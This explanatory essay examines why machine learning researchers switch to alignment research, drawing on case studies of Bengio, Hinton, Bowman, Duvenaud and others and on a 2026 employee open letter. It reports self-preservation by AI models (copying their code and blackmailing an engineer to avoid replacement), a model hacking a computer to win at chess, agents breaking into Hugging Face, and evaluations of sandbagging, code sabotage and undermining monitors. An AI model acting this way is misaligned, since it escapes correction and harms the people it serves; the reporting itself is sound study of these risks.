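# Why machine learning researchers move into AI alignment research

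## What counts as switching, and what stated reasons can show

Machine learning (ML) is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ML researchers study these programs in universities, companies and institutes, often to make them more accurate, faster or able to do more. Some leave that work for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Others share their worries about AI but stay where they are.

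Knowing why some researchers move and others do not helps with field-building, the courses, fellowships and outreach that universities, charities and companies run to bring people into the field. A course that teaches the arguments for concern about AI does little for someone who already accepts them but cannot find a job. The reasons also affect what outsiders can learn from a move. A professor who switches because she fears a catastrophe gives the public different information from one who switches because the grants are larger.

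### Alignment, safety and capabilities

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a goal must make sure it is the goal they really want. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in the way people intend, or in keeping with their values or norms. It defines capabilities as what a system can do and how well it does it.

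The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* separates the two using GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. But if a user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the last name blank, the model would usually fill in the right word. It could already translate but did not reliably do so on request. A typical alignment project addressed this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rated the model's answers and researchers trained it towards the answers the raters preferred.

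AI safety research is the wider field of preventing harm from AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes it as work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful, including assessing risks, monitoring systems in use and preparing society for failures. An "uplift study" is a safety project outside alignment. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and measure how much the model helps. If the task stands in for a step in making a weapon, the result indicates how dangerous the model would be if misused.

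Capabilities researchers try to build systems that can do more, for example by giving a model extra computing power while it works on an answer so that it can solve harder problems. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model works inside. A researcher might look for internal signals that appear when a model gives a false answer, then suppress them to see whether the answer changes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists interpretability alongside alignment among the lines of work that grew out of an earlier research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

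The border between capabilities and alignment research is harder to draw than these examples suggest. On one common understanding, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls task reliability, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Almost any improvement to a product would then count as alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do and improves its average performance, and alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the alignment researcher is interested mainly in the 0.1% it fails.

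*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds a criterion for judging a single project. Safety work often advances capabilities, and capabilities work can also advance safety, so a safety project should improve the balance between the two by more than a generally better model would have. Even so, two careful observers could disagree about how to classify a move from training larger models to training models on human feedback.

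The labels have also changed. According to the essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make worries about human extinction respectable, by grouping them with problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. Casper and colleagues leave self-driving cars out of their scope. Who answers yes to the survey question "do you work on AI safety?" will therefore depend on the year and on what respondents take the words to mean.

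### Five things called a switch

People use the word "switch" for at least five different career changes. A researcher may change her main subject, for example from image recognition to how humans can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. She may take on a side project, such as one alignment paper a year, while the rest of her group's work continues as before. She may change jobs but keep her subject, for example by leaving a university to train larger models at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) that has a reputation for caution. She may relabel her existing work as alignment. Or she may leave research for advocacy.

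From here on, "switch" means a lasting change of main subject from other ML to alignment. The other changes are useful for contrast. A researcher who takes on an alignment side project shows interest without giving up much. A researcher who changes jobs but keeps the same subject shows the effect an employer's offer can have when the research question stays fixed.

Researchers may adopt a new label only because of fashion or funding, and they may switch from "safety" to "alignment" or back. The essay on "AI safety" quotes a researcher who told its author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author remarks that five years earlier the same person might have claimed the reverse. Alignment benchmarks do little to settle such cases, since *Safetywashing* (2024) found that their scores largely track a model's general capability.

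The most instructive contrast with switching is advocacy, which can have the same motives but reach a different conclusion. David Krueger, an ML professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that interpretability, testing and alignment were all technically inadequate for superintelligent AI, and he called for governments to slow or pause development. For someone who holds that view, fear of catastrophe is a reason to leave the laboratory. The notes to an episode of the podcast For Humanity describe his journey "from deep learning researcher to public advocate", which could suggest a conversion, but Krueger testified that he was already worried about human extinction when he went to Montreal to study deep learning.

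### Push, pull and the steps between

Seven motives might explain a switch: sudden jumps in what AI can do, arguments that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, the influence of peers and mentors, discomfort with previous work, money and jobs, curiosity, and the practical usefulness of alignment methods.

Reasons for switching can be sorted into pushes, which are reasons to leave the old work, and pulls, which are reasons to take up the new. Discomfort is a push. Money, jobs, curiosity and usefulness are mostly pulls, and so is a mentor who works on alignment and has room for a student. Capability jumps and catastrophic risk arguments can be both. A new model may make a researcher's old problem look solved, or her old work look dangerous, while also giving her a system whose failures are worth studying. The mix presumably depends on where a person starts. Someone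 who trains ever larger models at a frontier lab can feel responsible for what comes of them, while someone who classifies medical images at a university has little reason to and so needs a stronger pull to switch.

A motive also has to come at the right stage of a switch. A researcher must hear of the alignment problem, believe it is real, care enough to consider changing her own work, see some part of the problem she can work on, and have an offer of a job, a grant or a supervisor. Talk among colleagues matters most for hearing of the problem. Arguments and jumps in AI capabilities affect whether she believes it is real. Discomfort can then make her concerned about her own work. Curiosity and the wish to be useful help her find a problem she can make progress on, and money matters mainly through the offer.

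Familiarity with the alignment problem and concern about AI risk do not always go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in ML. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew it only by name, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At the same time, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the figures cannot be generalized to all ML researchers, but they do show that "accepting the arguments" can mean quite different things. People who are open to alignment work also may not start it. In 97 interviews with ML researchers in 2022, most of those open to it still wanted to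 learn more, or wanted a specific research question or an incentive, before they would begin.

Only some of the people who pass one step pass the next, and these shares multiply. A large increase in the number of people who pass an early step can therefore lead to few additional switches if only a small share pass a later one.

### Why stated reasons mislead

Most evidence about motives comes from what researchers say about themselves, usually after the fact, when their memories can be wrong. People simplify the past. A researcher whose decision took two years and involved a chance meeting and a rejected grant application may later say she decided in the week a new model shocked her. She may also sincerely recall already holding beliefs that she adopted only after the move, when new colleagues gave her new arguments.

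People also like to look principled, so a researcher who switched both because they feared what they were building and because a fellowship paid more may give only the first reason in public.

Researchers have not always been under pressure to give the alarming answer, though. Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in the field human extinction was taboo, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement's preamble, which said that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A researcher who moved in 2018 may well have told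 a hiring committee that she was interested in robustness and kept quiet about extinction, while one who moved in 2024 had less reason to hide such a concern and perhaps something to gain by sounding worried. Stated reasons can therefore understate or overstate researchers' concern about extinction, depending on the date and the audience.

Stated reasons still show which motives researchers consider acceptable to mention, and they may point to one that an outsider would not have guessed. A stated reason deserves more weight if the researcher wrote it down before the move, or if stating it put her at a disadvantage. Even a sincere reason doesn't show how many other people had the same reason and did not move.

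An invented example illustrates this last problem. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 ML researchers accept the catastrophic risk arguments, and that 27 of those 600 switch to alignment. Of the 400 who do not accept the arguments, 3 switch. A journalist who interviews all 30 switchers finds that 27 of them, or 90%, accept the arguments, and may conclude that the arguments are what makes people switch. But only 4.5% of the researchers who accept the arguments switch, and the journalist never interviews the other 573.

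The steps explain the low figure. If half of the 600 care enough to consider a change (300), 30% of those see a problem they could work on (90), and 30% of those get an offer, 27 people switch. At the same rates, persuading all of the remaining 400 would raise the total from 27 to 45. Doubling the share who get an offer would instead raise it to 54, without persuading any of the 400.

In this example, accepting the arguments appears to make a difference, since those who accept them switch at six times the rate of those who do not. The journalist's 90% could not have shown this, because the same 27 and 3 switchers could also have come from a population in which both groups switch at the same rate.

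| Invented case | Accept the arguments | Of these, switch | Do not accept them | Of these, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example as told | 600 | 27 (4.5%) | 400 | 3 (0.75%) |
| Acceptance is more common | 900 | 27 (3.0%) | 100 | 3 (3.0%) |
| Nine switchers came to accept the arguments only after moving (beliefs as they stood before the move) | 591 | 18 (3.0%) | 409 | 12 (2.9%) |

If 900 of the 1,000 accept the arguments, acceptance has no connection with switching. If nine of the switchers came to accept the arguments only after switching, the sixfold difference almost disappears, though all 27 would honestly tell an interviewer that the arguments convince them. Finding out whether the arguments lead researchers to switch requires a record of what researchers believed beforehand, both those who switched and those who stayed.

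### Five dates for checking an account

Dates offer a simpler check on stated reasons, because an event cannot cause a decision made before it. GPT-3 may have led a researcher to change subject in 2021, but ChatGPT cannot have, since it was released in November 2022. Published papers are a poor guide to when a researcher decided to switch, because they usually appear many months after the work begins.

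- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, which can perform many tasks if the user finds the right prompt.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that follows ordinary instructions, and presents it as a research release.
- May 2023: Leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies sign the extinction-risk statement.
- From late 2023: Governments set up AI safety institutes, the British one (now the AI Security Institute) among the first; by 2026 Japan and Korea have them too.
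- 2026: Incidents involving AI agents, systems that act with little or no human oversight, multiply. Casper and colleagues, writing in July, call agents a rapidly growing source of risk and report that behaviour that undermines human control has become a major obstacle to safety testing.

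## Researchers' own accounts: surprising capabilities and changed minds

Several well-known researchers have used personal pages, messages to colleagues as they changed jobs, and interviews to explain how they came to worry about AI and what they then did. Of the six in the table, only Yoshua Bengio and Sam Bowman clearly switched to alignment. The others took up advocacy, moved in stages, changed employer, or came to doubt AI work without taking up alignment research. Three of the six went to Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes Claude.

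| Researcher | Earlier work | Date of change | What set it off | Reasons stated | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Deep learning, including ways to give neural networks deliberate reasoning | Winter and spring 2023; founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Human-level AI may be close, and nobody knows how to control it; love of his children and grandchild | Switch |
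| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto and Google | Neural networks and how they learn | 2022; left Google in May 2023 | A Google model that could explain a joke | Digital intelligence may be better than the human kind; misuse; his age | Advocacy |
| Sam Bowman, New York University | Neural network models of text | 2021–22 | Fast progress in language models generally | A possible catastrophe for which nobody had prepared | Switch, with a move to Anthropic |
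| David Duvenaud, University of Toronto | Probabilistic deep learning | About 2017, then June 2023 | No single event named | A wish to contribute to safety; admiration for the people in the field | Side project, then main subject at Anthropic; now studies society after human-level AI |
| John Schulman, OpenAI | Training the models behind ChatGPT; head of alignment science | August 2024 | No single event named | Deeper focus on alignment; a return to hands-on work | Change of employer; left Anthropic by February 2025 |
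| Michael Nielsen, Astera Institute | AI, 2011–15 | Second half of the 2010s | Growing doubts | The work no longer seemed wise to him | Essays on the dangers of technology |

### How a new model changes a decision

A surprising new model affects a researcher's plans mainly by changing her timeline, her estimate of when AI will match humans at most tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 5% chance of human-level AI before she retires and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. That makes the chance of such a catastrophe during her career 0.5%, and she leaves the problem to others. Then a model does things she expected to take decades, and she raises the 5% to 80%. The chance of a catastrophe during her career rises sixteenfold, to 8%, although she has heard no new argument and her opinion of the danger has not changed. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at one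 in a thousand may revise his timeline just as sharply and still change nothing, because his figure rises only from 0.005% to 0.08%.

The shorter timeline also changes how she sees her current work. Nobody will use the training method she is publishing this year to build human-level AI a century from now, but somebody might if it is only ten years away, so the argument about AI's future now concerns her own career.

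A capable model also gives a researcher something to experiment on. Filan (2025) interviewed Duvenaud about tests his team at Anthropic had built to find out whether a model could secretly work against the people using it. The team tested whether a model could hide a dangerous ability during an evaluation, slip a vulnerability into code it was helping write, undermine the monitoring of other models, or steer a person to a bad decision by summarizing documents selectively. In the decision tests, the models used fairly obvious tactics, such as dwelling on an option's drawbacks, and people mostly noticed. These experiments would have been pointless a few years earlier, because a model that cannot write code or summarize documents has nothing to sabotage. Duvenaud had been going to alignment workshops for years as an interested academic, and he told Filan that this workshop was the first where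 he had a serious body of technical work to talk about.

### Bengio's change of mind, step by step

Bengio knew the arguments long before he acted on them. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he had been aware of the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade, and that Krueger, his former student, had exposed him to these concerns. He had also read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping control of machines more capable than people. He understood Russell's reasoning but continued his own research as before.

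Bengio explained why in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Human-level AI had seemed decades or centuries away to him, and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI well before it became dangerous. Safety research also seemed premature, because AI that far in the future would probably use quite different methods, and it would be hard to design safety mechanisms for an unknown kind of system. He thought it was good that some people studied the subject, but he kept trying to give neural networks what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning.

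He had paid attention to the social effects of AI. His discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–18, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. But the remedies he had in mind were rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He had set the larger danger aside for reasons that all assumed it was far away, so a change in his timeline could undermine all of them.

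When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its performance impressed him more than its failures reassured him. He concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training, or more and better data.

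Unlike most people who tried ChatGPT, he had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might supply the deliberate reasoning it lacked. If scaling had already produced language ability, and he or somebody else could add the reasoning, human-level AI could hardly be centuries away. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Another researcher might have drawn the opposite practical conclusion and worked harder on the missing piece, since it had just become far more valuable.

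Bengio relied on an argument of Hinton's to judge how capable such systems would become. People share knowledge through speech at about 39 bits a second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would soon surpass it. Bengio also realized that a user could turn an innocuous model to malicious uses, at almost no cost, by prompting it or training it a little further. He mentioned AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent that can act on the internet.

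Bengio then signed the spring 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, he said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier and gave an "unexpected acceleration" as the reason. He said this within weeks of the decision, so it is better evidence than what he remembered three years later.

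He seems to have examined the case for worry thoroughly only after that. He read more of the safety literature and talked to people who expected things to go well. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped somebody would have a reassuring answer, but nobody did. The reading led him to what he called a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, while researchers, himself included, were racing to build one.

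Time reported that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust. In the 2023 essay he wrote about his grandchild, then 20 months old, and said that people brush aside the thought that their work may be destructive because they want to see themselves as good.

By 2026 he gave these feelings more weight. He told 80,000 Hours that reason alone is too weak in most people to overcome an emotion that pushes them the wrong way, and that in his case love of his children outweighed the wish to feel good about his work. He had earlier described the long timeline mostly as a belief he had held, though he admitted to "looking the other way". In 2026 he said that he had been hiding behind it. If that is right, ChatGPT affected him more by taking away an excuse than by teaching him something new. He had also been explaining the change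 to audiences for three years, which may have made his motives sound neater than they were at the time.

Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that the organization came out of a new scientific direction he had taken in 2023. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, and The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on it. By then he could cite tests in which a model that learned it was about to be replaced had copied its code into the system where its successor would run. In other tests, a Claude model had chosen to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, and another model had hacked a computer to win a chess game it was losing.

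LawZero's researchers want to separate prediction from action by training a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. An operator could then use it to screen an ordinary AI agent's actions. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and the system would reject the action if harm was likely.

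Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He evidently changed direction before he saw a solution, and work on the problem later made him hopeful.

### Hinton's regret and his departure from Google

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had always more or less ignored the threat that AI might wipe out humanity. Then PaLM, a large language model at Google, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so his change of mind may well have started before ChatGPT's launch, although Fortune dates both Hinton's and Bengio's growing concern to after it.

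In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reported Hinton's explanation, at a conference in May 2023, of how AI could lead to human extinction. Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain and, he said, hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of a model can also run on different machines and share whatever one of them learns. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind. He feared that people would sooner or later let such systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would seek control because it helps with almost any other goal.

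Fortune (2023) reported that he gave the *New York Times* a different reason for regretting his life's work, its potential for misuse. He said he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. That excuse can also justify staying in capabilities research, because a researcher who believes that others would do her work anyway has one less reason to stop.

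Journalists tend to oversimplify such regrets. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio has since written that he never said so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity on the idea of doing something useful.

Hinton said he left Google partly because he was 75 and partly because his view of digital intelligence had changed. Brown reported that Hinton did not think Google had done anything wrong in developing AI. According to The Spectator, he had previously left an American post because he objected morally to government funding for AI.

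Hinton responded differently from Bengio. He believed the problem was real and cared enough to change his life, and he took up advocacy. He said that he was sounding the alarm and wished he had a simple solution to push. Bengio was no surer of a solution in early 2023, but he was still running a large research programme that he could redirect, while Hinton was close to retirement.

### Researchers who were worried before ChatGPT

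Bowman studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and earned his doctorate in 2016 for work on early neural network models of text. In 2021 he wrote a forum post about a position paper meant to introduce his colleagues to AI risk. He said that conversations at conferences had given him the impression that a pretty large majority of active researchers did not know the arguments at all. He evidently knew them himself at least a year before ChatGPT was released.

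When Bowman started an alignment group at New York University, he wrote on an NYU page that research on large language models was leading to technology with much more impact than the field was used to, that the downside was potentially catastrophic, and that nobody seemed prepared to manage it. He named no particular model, but wrote that progress had accelerated dramatically through very large-scale self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw text without human labels. His group ran from 2022 to 2024, according to his personal page, and he now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic.

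Bowman gave his reasons while he was setting up the group, before he could know how the move would turn out, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped his account than most. The move was also a fairly small change for him. The systems that worried him had grown out of the ones he already studied, and he could apply his skills and much of his material to the new question. He kept his university post too, and his New York University page describes his work at Anthropic as an extended research leave. On both of his pages, he urges readers to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, so he may have been more willing than most to change his plans because of a moral argument.

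Duvenaud took longer to make the move, and part of the record predates ChatGPT. He became a professor at Toronto in 2016 and gained recognition for neural ODEs, networks that treat computation as a continuous process described by differential equations. Around 2017 he and a colleague, Roger Grosse, decided to "finally" try to contribute to AI safety, and each took on doctoral students to work on it.

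Vael Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* records Duvenaud's views in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. Duvenaud called his worries about AI pretty mainstream among AI safety people. He guessed that expensive systems able to match people in some kinds of intellectual work might arrive in five or ten years, and that everything would change quickly five or ten years after that. He allowed that it might take a decade or two longer.

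Yet his main research was still on another topic, which he described as a fun niche with satisfying technical problems that he could work on with a few people, without the giant engineering efforts of OpenAI or DeepMind. Asked what motivated him, he said that status was probably the main thing, and that people don't see their own motives very clearly. He also said that being around AI safety people was a huge motive, because some of them had raised his idea of what a human life could be like. He was particularly struck by how honest they were with themselves.

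According to his CV, Duvenaud joined Anthropic in June 2023 and led its alignment evaluations team until October 2024. He described the move to Filan as finally taking the plunge. ChatGPT came out between the two interviews and may have influenced him, but he did not mention it, and he was already worried and had a fairly short timeline before its release. The earlier record shows no full-time role in which he could act on those views. He took the Anthropic job six years after deciding to contribute, so if AI capabilities influenced the move, they probably did so late.

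He later left technical alignment too. Back in Toronto, with tenure, he told Filan that he wanted to work on things nobody else had an incentive to study. Alignment research at Anthropic had grown a lot by then, but few people were asking what would happen to humans who were no longer economically useful, even if alignment succeeded. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS, describes his main subject as keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests once human-level AI exists.

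Schulman is harder to classify. He co-founded OpenAI, helped lead the team that fine-tuned the models behind ChatGPT, and, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*, was already OpenAI's head of alignment science when he left in August 2024. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* (Sodium, 2024) reproduces his note to colleagues, in which he said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, return to hands-on technical work and work with people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He denied that he was leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. His stated reasons all concern what attracted him to the move, and a departing executive has obvious reasons to leave out any complaints about his old employer.

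By February 2025 he had left Anthropic as well. Fortune (2025), citing two unnamed sources, reported that he was joining the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. He had not responded to its request for comment. Anyone who listed him in autumn 2024 among researchers who had moved into alignment would have had to revise the list within months.

Nielsen's doubts predate the language models that alarmed Bengio and Hinton. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI. In an essay that grew out of a personal crisis, Nielsen (2024) wrote that he began to question the wisdom of that work in the second half of the 2010s. He later wrote about how a civilization can benefit from powerful technologies and still be safe, a question he applies to genetic engineering and climate as well as AI.

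### A new model or an old argument?

Bengio's history comes closest to separating the effect of a model from the effect of an argument. He knew the argument in 2019 and carried on as before, then began changing direction within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The argument alone was therefore not enough to move him, and ChatGPT alone seems not to have been enough either, since many researchers used it without changing direction. The likeliest explanation is that a surprising model moves people who already understand why it might matter. Even this case doesn't fully separate the two effects, because Bengio kept reading and debating through the spring of 2023, and the new arguments he met then may have contributed as much as GPT-4 did.

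PaLM surprised Hinton, and his surprise can't be separated from his reasoning about risk, because he explained it with a theory of digital intelligence that gave him most of his reason for alarm. Bowman responded to a trend that he already saw in light of the arguments about AI risk. Duvenaud accepted those arguments and liked the people who made them, and he did not mention a particular model.

Of the six, only Bengio and Hinton pointed to particular systems, and they have also received the most press coverage. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that researchers typically change their minds in a sudden shock. Bowman's and Duvenaud's concern grew over years, which makes a less dramatic story, and younger researchers who moved into alignment gradually would rarely have had reason to tell their stories in public.

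The six researchers also have ties to one another. Bengio drew on Hinton's argument and had taught Krueger, who introduced him to others. Hinton and Duvenaud both taught at Toronto, and Bowman, Duvenaud and Schulman all joined the same company. Their agreement may reflect shared conversations more than independent judgements of the same facts. They were also unusually free to change direction. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is probably easier for people who are already established, and Duvenaud and Bowman both kept university posts to return to.

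LeCun is the closest comparison. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, knew neural networks as well as they did, and watched the same models appear, but Fortune reports that he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. His timeline may have shortened less than theirs, or he may think advanced AI is much less likely to end in disaster, like the colleague who puts the probability at one in a thousand.

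Bengio has a psychological explanation for such disagreements. He says that researchers who build AI want to feel good about their work, which unconsciously biases them towards optimism. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that sceptics dismiss people who worry about AI in the same way, saying they have read too much science fiction or need to believe that their safety work is important. Such explanations did not persuade him when sceptics applied them to him, and he did not expect them to persuade anyone else. Bengio agreed that researchers have to answer the sceptics' arguments one by one.

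The objection also applies to Bengio's account of himself. If wanting to feel good about capabilities research once led him to see the danger as remote, wanting to feel good about LawZero could now lead him to overestimate the danger or how close a solution is. Bengio said in 2023 that his own thinking was probably still subject to such biases.

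## Resignations and open letters: discomfort with building stronger systems

A researcher who comes to think her own work may be dangerous can leave the field, either for advocacy or for something unrelated to AI. She can also keep her job and protest by signing letters or arguing with her managers, or she can switch to alignment research. Discomfort gives her a reason to stop what she is doing, but no reason to choose one of these responses over the others.

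### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI could make the future much better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They said the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or political tools to slow them all together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development",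 but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 867 signed under their own names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories. A few days later, Willison reported a count of 1,324. According to figures that thezvi quoted, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. These percentages use staff totals from LinkedIn and include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so they are not shares of ML researchers.

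A signature on the letter is weak evidence of discomfort. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her employer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be disastrous, complained that the wording could refer to today's security incidents or to human extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

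The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, wrote that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

Others were frightened, including some whose work makes models stronger. At least seven signatories listed job titles that included pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data before anyone trains it for particular tasks. One of the seven, David Clyde of OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, thought it prudent to be able to slow down. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that his company was making a catastrophe more likely by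 contributing to the race.

Seventy signatories added public comments, and none announced a change in their own work, so the letter is a clear example of people protesting but staying. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came closest to linking fear with a choice of subject. He wrote that he had dedicated his career to safety and alignment because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly, but he did not say that he had done other work first.

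Some signatories still expected to be punished for speaking out, and about a quarter withheld their names. The Hill reported that in an earlier letter, from 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Six of them stayed anonymous. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* suggests that speaking out is still risky. In it, three dismissed safety staff said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denied.

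### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* dates his move to Anthropic to May 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima carried, that he chose Anthropic because it was known for its safety efforts. He continued to work on pretraining there, so he changed employers but not research areas.

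On 8 September Coxon wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quoted the thread at length. In it, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

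Coxon objected to the race between AI companies, in which he thought no company could behave responsibly unless governments stepped in or all the companies slowed down together. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct, and he thought its safety work was sincere. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew.

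Coxon said his worry grew as models improved faster than he expected. Mint also mentions the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher hostile to Coxon's views, disputes Coxon's account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argues that Coxon already had these fears before he joined either company and timed his exit for publicity. If so, the work did not cause the fear, and Coxon did pretraining for three years despite it. His case would then be a better example of how long a worried person can stay than of how discomfort builds up.

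He forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because none vested until six. Anthropic went public in November, at about the time he would have received the first of them. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at a public event while admitting that he liked having it. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says that after some ridicule he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organizations. Forfeiting the Anthropic shares makes his stated reason for leaving more credible than signing an open letter would, but it does not make his forecast more likely to be right.

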